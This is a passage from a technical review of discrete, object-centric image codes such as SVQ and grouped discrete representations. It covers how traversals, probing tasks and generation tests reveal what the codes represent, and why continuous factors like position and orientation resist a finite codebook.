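| 0 | Several objects, often of the same kind |
| 0.001 | Mostly one object |
| 0.01 | Almost exclusively one object |

The middle penalty setting gave the best segmentation, but the comparison with LangSplatV2 used the strongest one. Li and colleagues suspect that a strong penalty harms objects that appear in few photographs, because each entry has to be learned separately.

The sharpest heatmaps are also less useful for finding codes that stand for properties. An entry for "red apple" stands for one object in one scene, much like a single code for a whole object. Without the penalty, one entry responded to both apples and to a red and a green toy chair. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the codebook can capture shared concepts such as "apple" and "toy chair", although an entry covering both has no obvious name. The heatmaps show where the model uses an entry, but the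 researchers did not swap entries to see what would change.

### Swapping one attribute of a patch

Grouped Discrete Representation (GDR) splits the codes for image patches into attributes, so researchers can edit part of a patch's description. *Grouped Discrete Representation Guides Object-Centric Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to give slot-based models a better target to reconstruct. With two groups of 64 codes, each patch gets a pair of indices. When a single number is needed, the model converts the pair, so (5, 3) becomes 5 + 64 × 3 = 197.

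The result of changing one code depends on how the model divides the patch vector. In *Organized Grouped Discrete Representation for Object-Centric Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the numbers a and b describe one attribute and c and d describe another. If the vector stores them in the order a, c, b, d, cutting it in half puts a with c and b with d. Each codebook then has to represent parts of both attributes, and some information is lost. A learned matrix that rearranges the vector before the cut is meant to prevent this. On ClevrTex, removing the matrix lowered the sum of two segmentation scores from 89.5 to 81.5.

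To see what the groups had learned, Zhao and colleagues picked a segmented region of an image at random, replaced one group's indices throughout the region with a random value, and decoded the result. Replacing the first group's indices changed the region's colour but kept its texture, while replacing the second group's indices destroyed the texture. They conclude that the first group roughly represents colour and the second texture.

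The evidence is stronger for colour than for texture. A surface has texture because neighbouring patches differ, so giving every patch the same value could flatten the texture whatever the second group represents. Swapping the second group's indices between a brick region and a fabric region would be a better test, because it would show whether the texture moves with the codes.

Even so, the split makes patch codes easier to edit. Recolouring a cube still means editing all of its patches, but only one index in each.

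Zhao and colleagues also coloured each patch by its index. With more groups, these maps distinguished objects from the background more clearly, but they caution that a more intuitive pattern does not guarantee better performance. Two groups worked best for images with one object and four for images with several. Eight sometimes scored highest but were unstable. In the later paper, they add that too many groups can make the representation omit some objects, and that training without labels cannot guarantee attributes that people would recognise.

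### Training a network to make the edit

In *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions*, Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023) train a second network to predict which patch codes have to change when one property does. They first train a VQ-VAE that encodes an image as an 8 by 8 grid of codes, and then freeze it. The second network learns from pairs of images that differ in one labelled factor. It receives the codes of the first image and an action, such as moving the object's colour one step along its range. It estimates which cells the action affects and which other cells each new code depends on, and then predicts the new codes.

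On Shapes3D, the edits usually changed only the intended factor, even for camera orientation, which alters pixels all over the picture. Changing an object's shape also slightly altered the background near it, and such errors could build up over repeated edits to the same picture.

The method had more trouble with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Making the hair blond often turned the face into a woman's, and making a woman bald noticeably lowered the image quality. Gendron and colleagues attribute this to associations in the data between blond hair and women and between baldness and men. Side effects in a traversal can therefore come from correlations in the training images, even between properties a person would consider separate.

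In the reverse test, the model received the images from before and after a change and had to name the factor responsible. The table gives the percentage it got right, with the range covering changes in both directions.

| Factor | Shapes3D | dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, wall or object colour | 73–100 | not tested |
| Orientation (camera or object) | 70–73 | 89–98 |
| Position | not varied | 22–38 |
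| Size | 45–51 | 0 |
| Shape | 13–22 | 21–23 |

Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time on Shapes3D, which has six factors, and 20% on dSprites, where the test covers five. Accuracy for shape was about the same as guessing on both datasets, and accuracy for position was not much higher. Gendron and colleagues note that the hardest changes involve different sets of grid cells before and after. Recolouring an object changes the codes in the cells it already covers, whereas moving it changes the codes in the cells it leaves and the cells it enters.

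Overall accuracy on Shapes3D was 90%, but the average over its twelve actions was 68%. Some factors change far more often than others in the data, which may explain the gap.

### What a few pictures can miss

*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) describes latent traversals as useful for noticing that a model has failed but unreliable for comparing models. A fair comparison would need many traversals, from different starting images, training runs and stages of training, and inspecting them all would be slow and subjective. A few examples can also miss an occasional side effect. If a code swap changes an object's shape 10% of the time, 16 independent swaps have about a 19% chance of showing no change in shape (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19).

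Researchers may also choose which traversals to print. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) includes one from the model with the highest DCI score out of 180, which shows what the approach can achieve but not what a typical model does. The paper studies what happens when two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, are strongly linked in the training images. The latent numbers for the linked factors remained entangled, and most overall disentanglement scores did not reflect this. The traversal starts from a combination of factors absent from the training data, where a model that relies on the link is more likely to fail.

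Codebook traversals can easily create combinations of codes that were absent from training. SVQ's decoder received at most 64 million of the 280 trillion possible object descriptions during training (400,000 steps of 40 images with four slots each). A strange picture after a swap may therefore reflect how the decoder handles an unfamiliar combination, and be weak evidence of what the code means in ordinary scenes.

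An unchanged picture is also ambiguous. The decoder may ignore the block, or a second block may also represent colour and keep the object red. SVQ's decoder also draws patches in sequence, so once it has drawn the top of a cube, it may complete the cube even if a code indicates a sphere. Swapping two blocks together can reveal whether both represent the same property, but 8 blocks form 28 pairs, and trying all 63² combinations of new codes for each pair would take 111,132 swaps for a single object.

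Some effects are too small to see, such as a shift of less than a pixel or a slight change in shade. Subtracting the reference picture from the new one makes faint differences visible, but this can fail with SVQ. If its decoder always picks the most likely patch code, swapping a code can change the probabilities without changing which patch codes it picks, and the two pictures will be identical.

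Traversals can still reveal problems that scores miss. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) trained models on simple shapes that varied in five factors, and all the models scored almost perfectly on an early measure of disentanglement. But the traversals showed that usually only two of the five latent numbers had been learned well, and even those could be entangled. On Shapes3D, Barin Pacela and colleagues show one latent number that changes only the viewing angle and another that changes several properties.

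### Counting the changes

A researcher can measure the effects of a traversal by making many swaps and using a separate classifier, trained on scenes with known properties to predict colour, shape, position and apparent size. The researcher picks objects and replacement codes at random, decodes each scene before and after the swap, and counts how often the classifier's prediction for each property changes. The model's own encoder would be a poor substitute for the classifier because it may make the same errors as the decoder.

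The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of 1,000 swaps per block that changed each property of the chosen object.

| Block | Colour | Shape | Position | Apparent size | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 80 | 75 | 0.50 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The last column shows the largest figure in each row divided by the row's sum, as in the modularity score, which uses mutual information. For block A, this is 89 ÷ 93 = 0.96.

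Block A controls colour almost exclusively. Changing its code changes the colour in 89% of swaps, which is as high as one could expect. If 64 codes are divided equally among 8 colours, 56 of the 63 possible replacements, or 89%, have a different colour from the original. A perfect block for three shapes would change the shape in only about 68% of swaps, so a lower percentage need not mean a worse block.

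Blocks B and C have the same score for different reasons. Block B changes position and apparent size together, as a block for depth would. The researcher could check whether the size changes with position as perspective predicts. Block C changes colour and shape, which have no such connection, so it mixes two properties. Block D has no visible effect, and the researcher would need to swap it together with other blocks to find out whether it duplicates them.

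The full table should also record how often the object disappears and how often other objects change. If the decoder samples patches at random, decoding the same codes twice shows how much the image varies without a swap.

This approach needs a classifier trained on labelled properties. In *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020) developed a measure that does not. They generate pairs of images that differ in one latent number and test how well a network can tell which number changed. They report that the measure agrees well with scores that require the true factors. However, it could rate block C in the invented example highly, because a network could learn to recognise a block by a distinctive effect that involves two properties, such as often changing colour and shape together.

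### Testing whether people understand the controls

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use a model's latent numbers. Participants saw a target image and a second image, which they could change with one slider per latent number. They had to move the sliders until the two images matched closely enough.

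The researchers used dSprites and a set of curves, each made from a straight line and a wave. For each dataset, 15 online participants tried a standard VAE, a plain autoencoder and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. The table gives the average percentage of targets they matched.

| Model | dSprites | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75 | 83 |
| VAE | 51 | 63 |
| Plain autoencoder | 15 | 34 |

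Other participants looked at still pictures and guessed whether one latent number was low, medium or high, using either rows of traversals or groups of example images. This task did not clearly distinguish the models. With example images of the curves, participants were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They could match pictures by eye without understanding what the latent number did, so correct answers in such a test are weak evidence that a representation is readable.

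Participants had particular trouble with traversals of horizontal position and rotation. The pictures ran from left to right, and in the horizontal traversals the shape moved in the same direction as the row. Participants judged vertical position almost perfectly. They did little better than guessing on rotation, because a full turn brings the shape back to its starting orientation, so the lowest and highest values look alike.

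In a further experiment with handwritten digits, one model had a discrete control for the digit and sliders for its style. Participants matched 73% of the targets with it, compared with 38% with a plain autoencoder, and those who described their thinking aloud liked being able to choose the digit directly. This is encouraging for discrete codes, but the researchers trained that control with digit labels, whereas SVQ trains without labels. The researchers also excluded online participants who failed to match any digit, which probably made the hardest models look easier to use than they were.

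The same test would be harder with SVQ. A CLEVR-Easy scene would need 32 menus of 64 codes, and the codes have no order, so a participant could not move a control gradually and watch the match improve. Ross and colleagues warn that many tens of controls may overwhelm people, and suggest letting them group the controls and add their own labels. SVQ's slots already group the menus by object, eight for each, and a participant's labels for one object's codes would also apply to the others.

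## Do the codes carry the properties? Tests on prediction, reasoning and generation

Traversals show how a code affects a picture. To test whether a separate program can use the codes, researchers usually freeze the image model and train a second network or a simple classifier on its output. If the classifier can predict an object's colour, the codes contain the colour in a usable form. The results for Wu and colleagues' model depend heavily on the form in which the second network receives the codes, and on who ran the test.

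### Finding the odd one out

Wu and colleagues built a puzzle from 2D Sprites. Each picture has four objects, one in each quarter, and exactly one object has a property no other shares. It might be the only star or the only green object. The second network, a small transformer, has to pick the quarter that contains it, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

The image models trained on all 12 shapes and 7 colours. The transformer then learned the puzzle from pictures with 9 of the shapes and 4 of the colours, and the test used the other 3 shapes and 3 colours. SVQ therefore had codes for the test objects, but the transformer had to apply what it had learned to new codes.

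The transformer received SVQ's codes as either prototype vectors or bare indices. The table also includes patch codes from a VQ-VAE and from the dVAE, the discrete autoencoder that SVQ uses to produce its images.

| Input to the transformer | Training steps to reach 98% on familiar objects | Accuracy on new shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|
| SVQ, prototype vectors | 27,000 | 99.1% |
| SysBinder, continuous blocks | 27,000 | 67.6% |
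| VQ-VAE, prototype vectors | 54,500 | 55.6% |
| SVQ, indices | 77,000 | 46.8% |
| dVAE, continuous | 32,000 | 29.5% |
| dVAE, discrete | 37,000 | 26.7% |
| VQ-VAE, indices | 77,000 | 24.0% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that SVQ's vectors did better than SysBinder's because SVQ's are fixed. SysBinder's blocks differ slightly from one blue object to the next, and the transformer may learn accidental patterns in those differences. Of the four versions of the patch codes, only the VQ-VAE's prototype vectors did better than guessing. They scored well above 25%, and above SVQ's indices, though Wu and colleagues write that the patch codes did no better than guessing.

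The transformer also needs each object's rough position to answer correctly, so the 99.1% shows that SVQ's codes record at least which quarter of the picture an object is in.

### What an index leaves out

Replacing indices with prototype vectors raised the score from 46.8% to 99.1%, even though an index and its vector identify the same codebook entry. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to duplicate codes. SVQ has 64 codes per codebook and 2D Sprites has 7 colours, so several codes can stand for blue. If codes 12 and 45 both mean blue, their prototype vectors may be close together, but the indices alone don't show that the codes are related. The transformer could then treat two blue objects as different colours and mistake either for the odd one out.

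With familiar colours, the transformer can gradually learn from the correct answers that 12 and 45 are interchangeable, which may be why it needed almost three times as many training steps. It gets no such answers for new colours. Another possible cause is that transformers usually convert each index into a vector learned during training, and the vectors for indices that never came up would still have their random starting values.

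This weakens the claim that discrete codes are symbols that a program can compare exactly. Two objects with the same index in a colour block probably have the same colour, but objects with different indices may also share a colour. Suppose nine codes stand for blue and the encoder uses them equally often. Two blue objects would then have the same index only one time in nine. A program that counts blue objects would need a person to compile a list of all nine codes.

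SVQ's best result also came from using the codes as points in a continuous space, where a network can use the distances between them. Restricting each block to 64 points seems to have helped, but the index alone was not enough to achieve that result.

### Adding up property values

For a second task, on CLEVR-Hard, Wu and colleagues gave every shape, colour and material a number. The network had to output the sum of the highest shape, colour and material numbers in each picture. In their example, a matte red cylinder has the numbers 0, 5 and 4, and a shiny blue sphere has 1, 3 and 6. The highest values are 1, 5 and 6, so the answer is 12.

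A second test used 50 held-out kinds of object. The network might have trained on each of their properties separately, but never on these combinations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Input to the network | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysBinder, continuous blocks | 79.6 | 70.1 | 9.5 |
| SVQ, prototype vectors | 75.9 | 71.2 | 4.7 |
| SVQ, indices | 68.2 | 64.5 | 3.7 |
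| dVAE, discrete | 27.5 | 19.9 | 7.7 |

The other patch codes did about as badly as dVAE's. SVQ's vectors did slightly worse than continuous blocks on familiar combinations and about equally well on new ones. The difference of about one point on new combinations could be chance, because Wu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs. Scores for discrete codes dropped less from familiar to new combinations, which fits the idea that these codes are easier to recombine, though they also started from a lower score.

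Relative to vectors, indices did much better here than in the odd-one-out puzzle. This supports the duplicate-code explanation, because the network could learn the number for each colour code during training, even if several codes had the same number. The task does not involve position.

### A rival team's comparison

*Neural Concept Binder* found much less information in the codes of Wu and colleagues' Neural Language of Thought Model (NLoTM), whose encoder is SVQ. Its test used a separate decision tree for each property, trained on between 20 and 2,000 labelled examples, and averaged the accuracies over the properties and three training runs.

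| Source of the codes | CLEVR-Easy, 2,000 examples | CLEVR-Easy, 20 examples | CLEVR, 2,000 examples | CLEVR, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBinder, continuous blocks | 99.8 | 64.9 | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| NCB | 99.0 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 88.6 |
| SysBinder, choices hardened gradually | 95.8 | 54.6 | 88.9 | 58.6 |
| SysBinder, rounded after training | 92.5 | 62.6 | 86.2 | 49.8 |
| NLoTM | 84.4 | 37.1 | 54.1 | 41.5 |
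| Guessing | 22.9 | 22.9 | 36.5 | 36.5 |

NCB's short lists of cluster numbers were almost as informative as the continuous blocks they came from with 2,000 examples, and much more useful with 20. A SysBinder description on CLEVR-Easy has 2,048 decimals, so a decision tree trained on only 20 examples can easily find one that separates them by chance. Another kind of classifier might have used the continuous blocks better.

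Position was not among the predicted properties. The trees for CLEVR predicted shape, colour, material and size, and the score of a SysBinder variant that learned nothing confirms this. It scored 36.46% however many examples the trees had, which is exactly the average accuracy of guessing among 3 shapes, 8 colours, 2 materials and 2 sizes ((33.3 + 12.5 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4). NCB's high scores therefore do not measure how well its codes record where an object is.

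NLoTM's 54.1% on CLEVR is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' results. In their CLEVR-Hard task, a network that received only indices was right 68.2% of the time, even though it usually had to get three properties right at once. If errors in the three were independent, the network would have to get each property right about 88% of the time.

Several differences could explain the conflict:

- **Training.** The NCB team trained NLoTM themselves and refer readers to the original paper for its details. Wu and colleagues published settings for CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard but not for the original CLEVR, which has smaller objects. NLoTM did far better on CLEVR-Easy.
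- **Failed runs.** NLoTM's standard deviation on CLEVR was 19 points, compared with 1 for continuous SysBinder. With only three runs, one or two failures could account for much of the low average.
- **Duplicate codes.** If the trees received indices, they had to learn the meaning of each code separately. Twenty examples cannot cover a codebook of 64. NCB's blocks mostly had fewer clusters on CLEVR-Easy, so each example covered more of them.
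- **The classifier.** Wu and colleagues used an eight-layer transformer, which can combine information from many blocks more flexibly than a decision tree.

A researcher could separate these causes by training the trees on Wu and colleagues' own model, once with indices and once with prototype vectors. Without that test, the table is good evidence that NCB's codes are easy to use but weaker evidence that SVQ's codes lack the information.

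### Generating new scenes

Wu and colleagues also compared the pictures that NLoTM's prior generates from SVQ codes with pictures generated from patch codes. On 2D Sprites, they again counted how many of 128 pictures followed the odd-one-out rule. SVQ had trained on pictures without this rule, so the prior had to learn it from the codes. The table also gives FID (lower is better).

| 2D Sprites pictures | FID: VQ-VAE | FID: dVAE | FID: NLoTM | Rule followed: VQ-VAE | Rule followed: dVAE | Rule followed: NLoTM |
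|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 objects | 14.8 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 28.9% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| 4 objects | 26.4 | 19.2 | 17.9 | 21.9% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
| 4 objects, textured background | 58.1 | 66.1 | 58.5 | 19.5% | 30.5% | 42.2% |

On plain backgrounds, NLoTM and dVAE followed the rule about equally often, differing by one picture in the first row and five in the second. A prior could therefore learn a rule about shapes and colours from the patch codes in simple scenes. With textured backgrounds, however, NLoTM got 15 more pictures right than dVAE.

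The two measures disagree in the last row. The VQ-VAE had the best FID by a small margin, but fewer than one in five of its pictures followed the rule, less than half the share for NLoTM. Wu and colleagues suggest that the VQ-VAE used more of its capacity on the background, which fills much of the picture and strongly affects FID. A low FID is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the properties of objects correctly.

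"Neural Language of Thought Models" reports only FID for the CLEVR datasets. NLoTM scored 32.5 on CLEVR-Easy, 43.1 on CLEVR-Hard and 84.5 on CLEVR-Tex, compared with 40.3, 65.9 and 112.8 for dVAE, the next best. Some of dVAE's pictures had overlapping objects or more objects than any training scene. Doubling dVAE's prior from 8 to 16 layers lowered its FID on CLEVR-Hard only to 60.8.

The two models use the same network to turn patch codes into pixels, so that network cannot explain the difference. Sequence length might explain it, since a CLEVR-Hard scene takes 64 SVQ codes but 1,024 patch codes. The comparison supports describing objects rather than patches, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating an object's properties.

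### Patch codes in Atari games

IRIS is a program that learns to play Atari video games inside its own simulation of them. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), IRIS turns each frame into discrete codes and predicts the next codes, much as a language model predicts words, but such codes lose fine spatial detail. In the bachelor's thesis *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu (2025) tested whether particular codes in IRIS represent particular attributes of objects.

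IRIS encodes each frame as a 4×4 grid of codes from a codebook of 512. Lu collected 100 episodes from each of four games, with every object's true location. Lu hypothesized that a fixed set of grid cells determines each attribute, such as the ball's position in Breakout.

Lu tried two ways of finding these cells. First, Lu compared frames that differed in a single attribute and counted the cells whose codes changed substantially, meaning that the old and new codes belonged to different clusters of prototype vectors. Second, Lu trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict the attribute from all 16 codes, then shuffled the codes in one cell at a time to see how much worse the predictions got.

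| Attribute | Cells whose codes often changed | Most important cells for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball position | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8 |
| Chopper Command, player position | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Demon Attack, player position | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 15 |
| Pong, player position | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 |
| Pong, opponent position | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 |

The methods agreed only partly, and only in Pong. Lu trusts the forests more and considers their results consistent with the hypothesis, but calls for further tests. These are needed because the most important cells changed for four of the five attributes when the forests were trained on a smaller selection of frames.

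If the grid cells in the Pong result are numbered row by row from 0, cells 3, 7, 11 and 15 form the right-hand column, where the player's paddle moves up and down. The model may then record the paddle's position by which cell contains it, as any patch-based code could, without having a code for "paddle height".

Lu also changed single codes and decoded the results. In Breakout, one code affected both the paddle and the ball, and its effect depended on the codes in other cells. Two frames that differed in only one attribute usually had different codes in nearly every cell. When Lu filled the grid with codes that the encoder never used, the decoder still drew a plausible Breakout screen, so the decoder must supply much of the picture. Lu advises against using a plain VQ-VAE to learn symbols for objects. But all the attributes in the thesis were positions, so it doesn't show whether IRIS has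 clearer codes for colour or shape.

### Predicting hundreds of steps ahead

Discrete codes can help when a model has to predict a long sequence. In *Discrete JEPA*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared their discrete model with I-JEPA, an image model that learns by predicting continuous representations of hidden patches. Their model describes an image of a single object with eight codes from a codebook of 1,024. The codes describe the image as a whole, and none is assigned to an object.

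In one test, an object changed colour in a pattern, such as red, blue, red, blue. After four frames, a second network predicted about 200 more, and a classifier read the object's properties from each prediction. With discrete codes, colour accuracy stayed at 100% throughout, while the continuous versions became much less accurate. The version of I-JEPA that kept all its patch vectors was more accurate on position at first, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their codes lose spatial precision.

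Discrete codes have an advantage when predicting long sequences because of how errors accumulate. A slightly wrong continuous prediction becomes the starting point for the next one, so small errors add up. A discrete prediction has to be one of the listed codes, and if the network picks the right one, the next step starts with no error.

In the other test, one of four white balls took on a colour at each step, and the network had to continue the pattern for 1,000 steps. The table gives LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (lower is better).

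| Step | Discrete JEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0028 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.0114 |
| 200 | 0.0189 | 0.0578 |
| 1,000 | 0.0242 | 0.1554 |

I-JEPA was more accurate at first but fell behind by step 50. Baek and colleagues see the stable patterns as evidence of deliberate reasoning, but the lack of accumulating error is enough to explain them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness, since I-JEPA uses 64 patch vectors and a different training loss.

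The objects stay still in both tests, so predicting position means remembering a fixed location, yet the discrete codes still initially did worse. In the ball test, the decoder also receives a picture of all four balls in white, so the codes only have to indicate which ball is coloured and what colour it is, a choice from a short list.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

Wu and colleagues tested NLoTM on more realistic objects, using 3D scans of shoes, bottles, cans and cups from Google Scanned Objects, a collection of household items. With the settings for CLEVR-Hard, the model generated recognisable but overly smooth objects and had an FID of 114.2. Using 256 codes per codebook and a larger prior lowered the FID to 72.7. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one helped, and they did not test whether the codes separated colour from shape. They describe the model as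 proven only on synthetic datasets.

Later work has applied discrete codes to photographs, but with other goals. *Slot-MLLM* (2025) turns photographs into discrete codes tied to objects, so that a language model can use them. It evaluates how closely reconstructions match the originals and whether each code attends to one object. The reconstructed objects stayed in place, whereas an older method with more codes often shifted them. This suggests that the codes preserve rough position, but codes that mix all of an object's properties can also produce a good reconstruction.

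Separating objects is harder in photographs than in rendered scenes. *Vector-Quantized Vision Foundation Models for Object-Centric Learning* (2025) reports tests of slot-based models that use quantised features from a large pretrained network. One such model scored an ARI of 87.3 for object pixels on the rendered scenes of ClevrTex, but only 27.4 and 22.2 on the photographs of COCO and VOC. If a slot covers half a bus and part of the road, its colour code does not describe a single object.

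DisParQ and Liu's experiment also used real photographs or videos. None of these studies measures whether separate codes carry the colour, shape and position of an object in a photograph, so the evidence for codes that represent single properties comes from rendered scenes with a few simple objects.

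## Why position and pose resist a finite list of codes

SVQ describes a scene entirely in discrete codes. Wu and colleagues call this a limitation because "factors such as position and pose are continuous", and they suggest combining discrete and continuous parts. They also compare an object's attributes, including its position, to words. But their main example in favour of separate codebooks has five colours and five shapes and keeps the object in one place. It works because colours and shapes, unlike positions, come in a definite number.

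A finite list of codes has four problems representing a continuous factor. It records values imprecisely, and its indices do not show which values are close together. It may not match the shape of the factor. Orientation, for example, is circular, because an object that keeps turning returns to its starting orientation. Finally, a tiny movement can change the code. A method can fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

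### Precision

Suppose K codes divide a length L into equal bins, and the decoder draws each object at the centre of its bin. Each bin is L/K wide, so the largest error is half of that, L/(2K). If objects are equally likely to be anywhere along the length, the average squared error is (L/K)²/12, so the root-mean-square (RMS) error, a measure of the typical error, is L/(K√12).

SVQ's codebooks for the CLEVR datasets have 64 codes each, and the images are 128 pixels wide. If a codebook represents only horizontal position, its bins can be 2 pixels wide. If it must also represent vertical position or orientation, the factors have to share the 64 codes.

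| Factors in one codebook of 64 | Bins | Largest error | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 64 bins of 2 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.6 pixels |
| x and y | 8 × 8 bins of 16 pixels | 8 pixels on each axis | 4.6 pixels on each axis |
| x, y and orientation | 4 × 4 × 4 bins of 32 pixels and 90° | 16 pixels on each axis, 45° | 9.2 pixels on each axis, 26° |

Dividing each of d factors into n bins takes n^d codes. Keeping 2-pixel bins for both x and y would take 64² = 4,096 codes, and adding 64 orientations would raise that to 262,144. Halving the error in all three factors would multiply the number of codes by eight. A learned codebook can use bins of other shapes, but even hexagons, the most efficient shape in a plane, would lower the average squared error by only about 4% compared with squares.

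These errors are large compared with the objects. For a square object 40 pixels wide, overlap is the area that the drawn and true squares share, divided by the total area they cover. An error of 1 pixel along one axis leaves an overlap of 95%. Along both axes, an error of 8 pixels leaves 47%, and an error of 16 pixels leaves 22%.

SVQ can avoid much of this problem because it has several codebooks for each object. If one codebook encoded only x and another only y, each could divide its axis into 2-pixel bins. In the published traversals, one block controlled left-right placement, although another mixed placement with size. Two codebooks can also share an axis, with one giving a coarse position and the other a fine one. Two codebooks of 64 codes each would then distinguish 4,096 positions, or 32 per pixel. With B codebooks per axis, the largest error is L/(2K^B), so each added codebook divides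 it by K.

Precision therefore takes few codes if the model learns to divide the work this way, but SVQ's training doesn't require it to. Enlarging every codebook has its own drawback, since the pictures Wu and colleagues generated broke the dataset's rule more often when the codebooks were larger.

DisParQ lost little accuracy when it quantised its attributes, but this does not show that quantisation preserves position. The tests were about what a photograph shows rather than where things are in it, and the decoder received the location of each part separately.

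### Order

Code indices are only labels, so consecutive codes need not represent nearby positions. If code 12 places an object 40 pixels from the left edge, code 13 may place it at 42 pixels or at 110.

The lack of order among codes does no harm for shape, since a cube is not between a sphere and a cylinder. But many useful questions about position involve order or distance. A program can tell whether one object is to the left of another with a single comparison of their coordinates. With only unordered codes, it needs a separate answer for each pair of different codes, and 64 codes form 2,016 pairs. If an object moves three bins per frame, a program can predict its next position by adding 3 to an ordered value, but with unordered codes it has to learn which code follows each of the others.

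Exact matching, one of the main attractions of discrete codes, is also less useful for position. Two red cubes in a scene can share a colour code, but they can't be in the same place.

Zhao and colleagues give each attribute its own index, but this does not restore the order of the attribute's values. For example, the pairs (2, 1) and (2, 4) don't show whether value 1 of the second attribute is closer to value 4 than to value 60.

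Networks usually represent a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so all categories are equally far apart. Friede and colleagues therefore placed the categories of their discrete model along a line.

Training encourages neighbouring categories on the line to stand for similar pictures, which placing them on a line does not ensure by itself. This happens because the encoder chooses its categories partly at random. Suppose two categories are both likely for one picture. The penalty in the training loss is the same whichever two they are, because it does not depend on their order. But if they are far apart, the decoder may receive any value between them, including values that stand for quite different pictures. If they are neighbours, the possible values cover a much shorter stretch of the line, so the reconstruction error is smaller when similar pictures have neighbouring categories.

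SVQ's loss isn't designed to preserve the order of positions, but its prototype vectors may still preserve some of it. If the encoder's output changes smoothly as an object moves, it passes from the region around one prototype to the region around an adjacent one. Codes for neighbouring positions are then likely to have nearby vectors, which is useful to a network that receives the vectors but not to someone who reads only the indices.

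The scalar codebooks in QLAE make order easier to recover. Hsu and colleagues store each codebook's values in an arbitrary sequence, so index 3 may hold a smaller number than index 2, but sorting the numbers puts them in order. They also report that decoding values between two entries can produce meaningful pictures, which vector quantisation does not support.

### Wrap-around, rotation and symmetry

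A line of ordered values suits horizontal position, but orientation wraps around. A model that places orientations on a line from 0 to 1 has to cut the circle somewhere. If the cut is at 0 degrees, an object turned by 1 degree gets a value near 0 and an object turned by 359 degrees gets a value near 1, even though their orientations differ by only 2 degrees. A single continuous number has the same problem, because no continuous function can give every point on a circle its own place on a line. The usual solution is to use two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle.

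An unordered codebook of 64 codes can divide the circle into steps of 5.6 degrees, and the codes on either side of 0 degrees are no further apart than any other pair. Placing the codes on a line restores their order but puts those two codes at opposite ends, even though their angles are close. Rounding the sine and cosine separately avoids this false gap but leaves many codes unused. If each has 8 values, the combinations form an 8-by-8 grid, and a circle that just fits inside the grid passes through only 28 of the 64 cells. The average step then grows to about 13 degrees.

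Position and colour can wrap around, as orientation does. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary grid world in which an object that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite one, and its colour moves in steps around a circle of hues. Colour is a discrete factor in CLEVR because the designers chose eight colours. People have names for broad ranges of hue, but few have names for ranges of position finer than "left" or "near the middle".

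Higgins and colleagues use such examples to define disentanglement by changes that keep an object's identity the same, such as moving, recolouring or turning it. If these changes fall into separate kinds, a disentangled representation has a separate part for each kind, and a change of one kind affects only its own part. Each part can contain several numbers. The two parts for position don't have to follow the horizontal and vertical axes, since any rotation of those axes works.

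This definition shows why rotation in three dimensions is harder than rotation around one axis. Rotations around different axes do not commute, so the result depends on their order. Take an arrow that points up along the z-axis. A quarter turn around the x-axis lays it along the y-axis, and a quarter turn around the y-axis then leaves it there. In the opposite order, the arrow ends up along the x-axis. Rotations around x, y and z are therefore not separate kinds of change, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that a single part of the representation must hold the whole orientation.

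A model that encodes orientation as a single part with a single codebook again loses precision. The share of all possible orientations within an angle θ of a given code is (θ − sin θ)/π, with θ in radians. For 64 codes to cover every orientation, each must cover at least 1/64 of them on average, which requires an angle of about 38 degrees. However the model arranges its codes, some orientation will be at least that far from the nearest one. For rotation around a single axis, 64 evenly spaced codes give a largest error of only 2.8 degrees.

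Three codebooks could instead record an orientation as three turns made in a fixed order. They would allow 262,144 combinations, but a person could not read or edit the codes separately, because the effect of changing one turn depends on the other two. Some orientations can also be described by more than one combination. These problems do not arise in CLEVR, where objects stand on the floor and turn only around a vertical axis.

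Symmetry also makes some orientations impossible to tell apart. A sphere or an upright cylinder looks the same however far it turns, so an encoder cannot recover its orientation from a picture. A plain cube looks the same after every quarter turn. If 64 codes divided a full turn evenly, codes 1, 17, 33 and 49 would all produce the same picture of a cube, and the encoder could use any of them. For the monkey's head in ClevrTex, the same four codes would produce four different views. Which orientation codes are interchangeable depends on the object's shape, so a person would need to look at the shape block to interpret the orientation block.

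Continuous models also have trouble with symmetric objects, and discrete codes can express the uncertainty better. Suppose a network has to predict a cube's orientation, and identical-looking training pictures are labelled 0 degrees half the time and 90 degrees the other half. A network that outputs one number and minimises the squared error will predict 45 degrees, which is as far as possible from a correct orientation. A network that outputs a probability for each code can assign half to 0 degrees and half to 90.

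### Small movements that change the code

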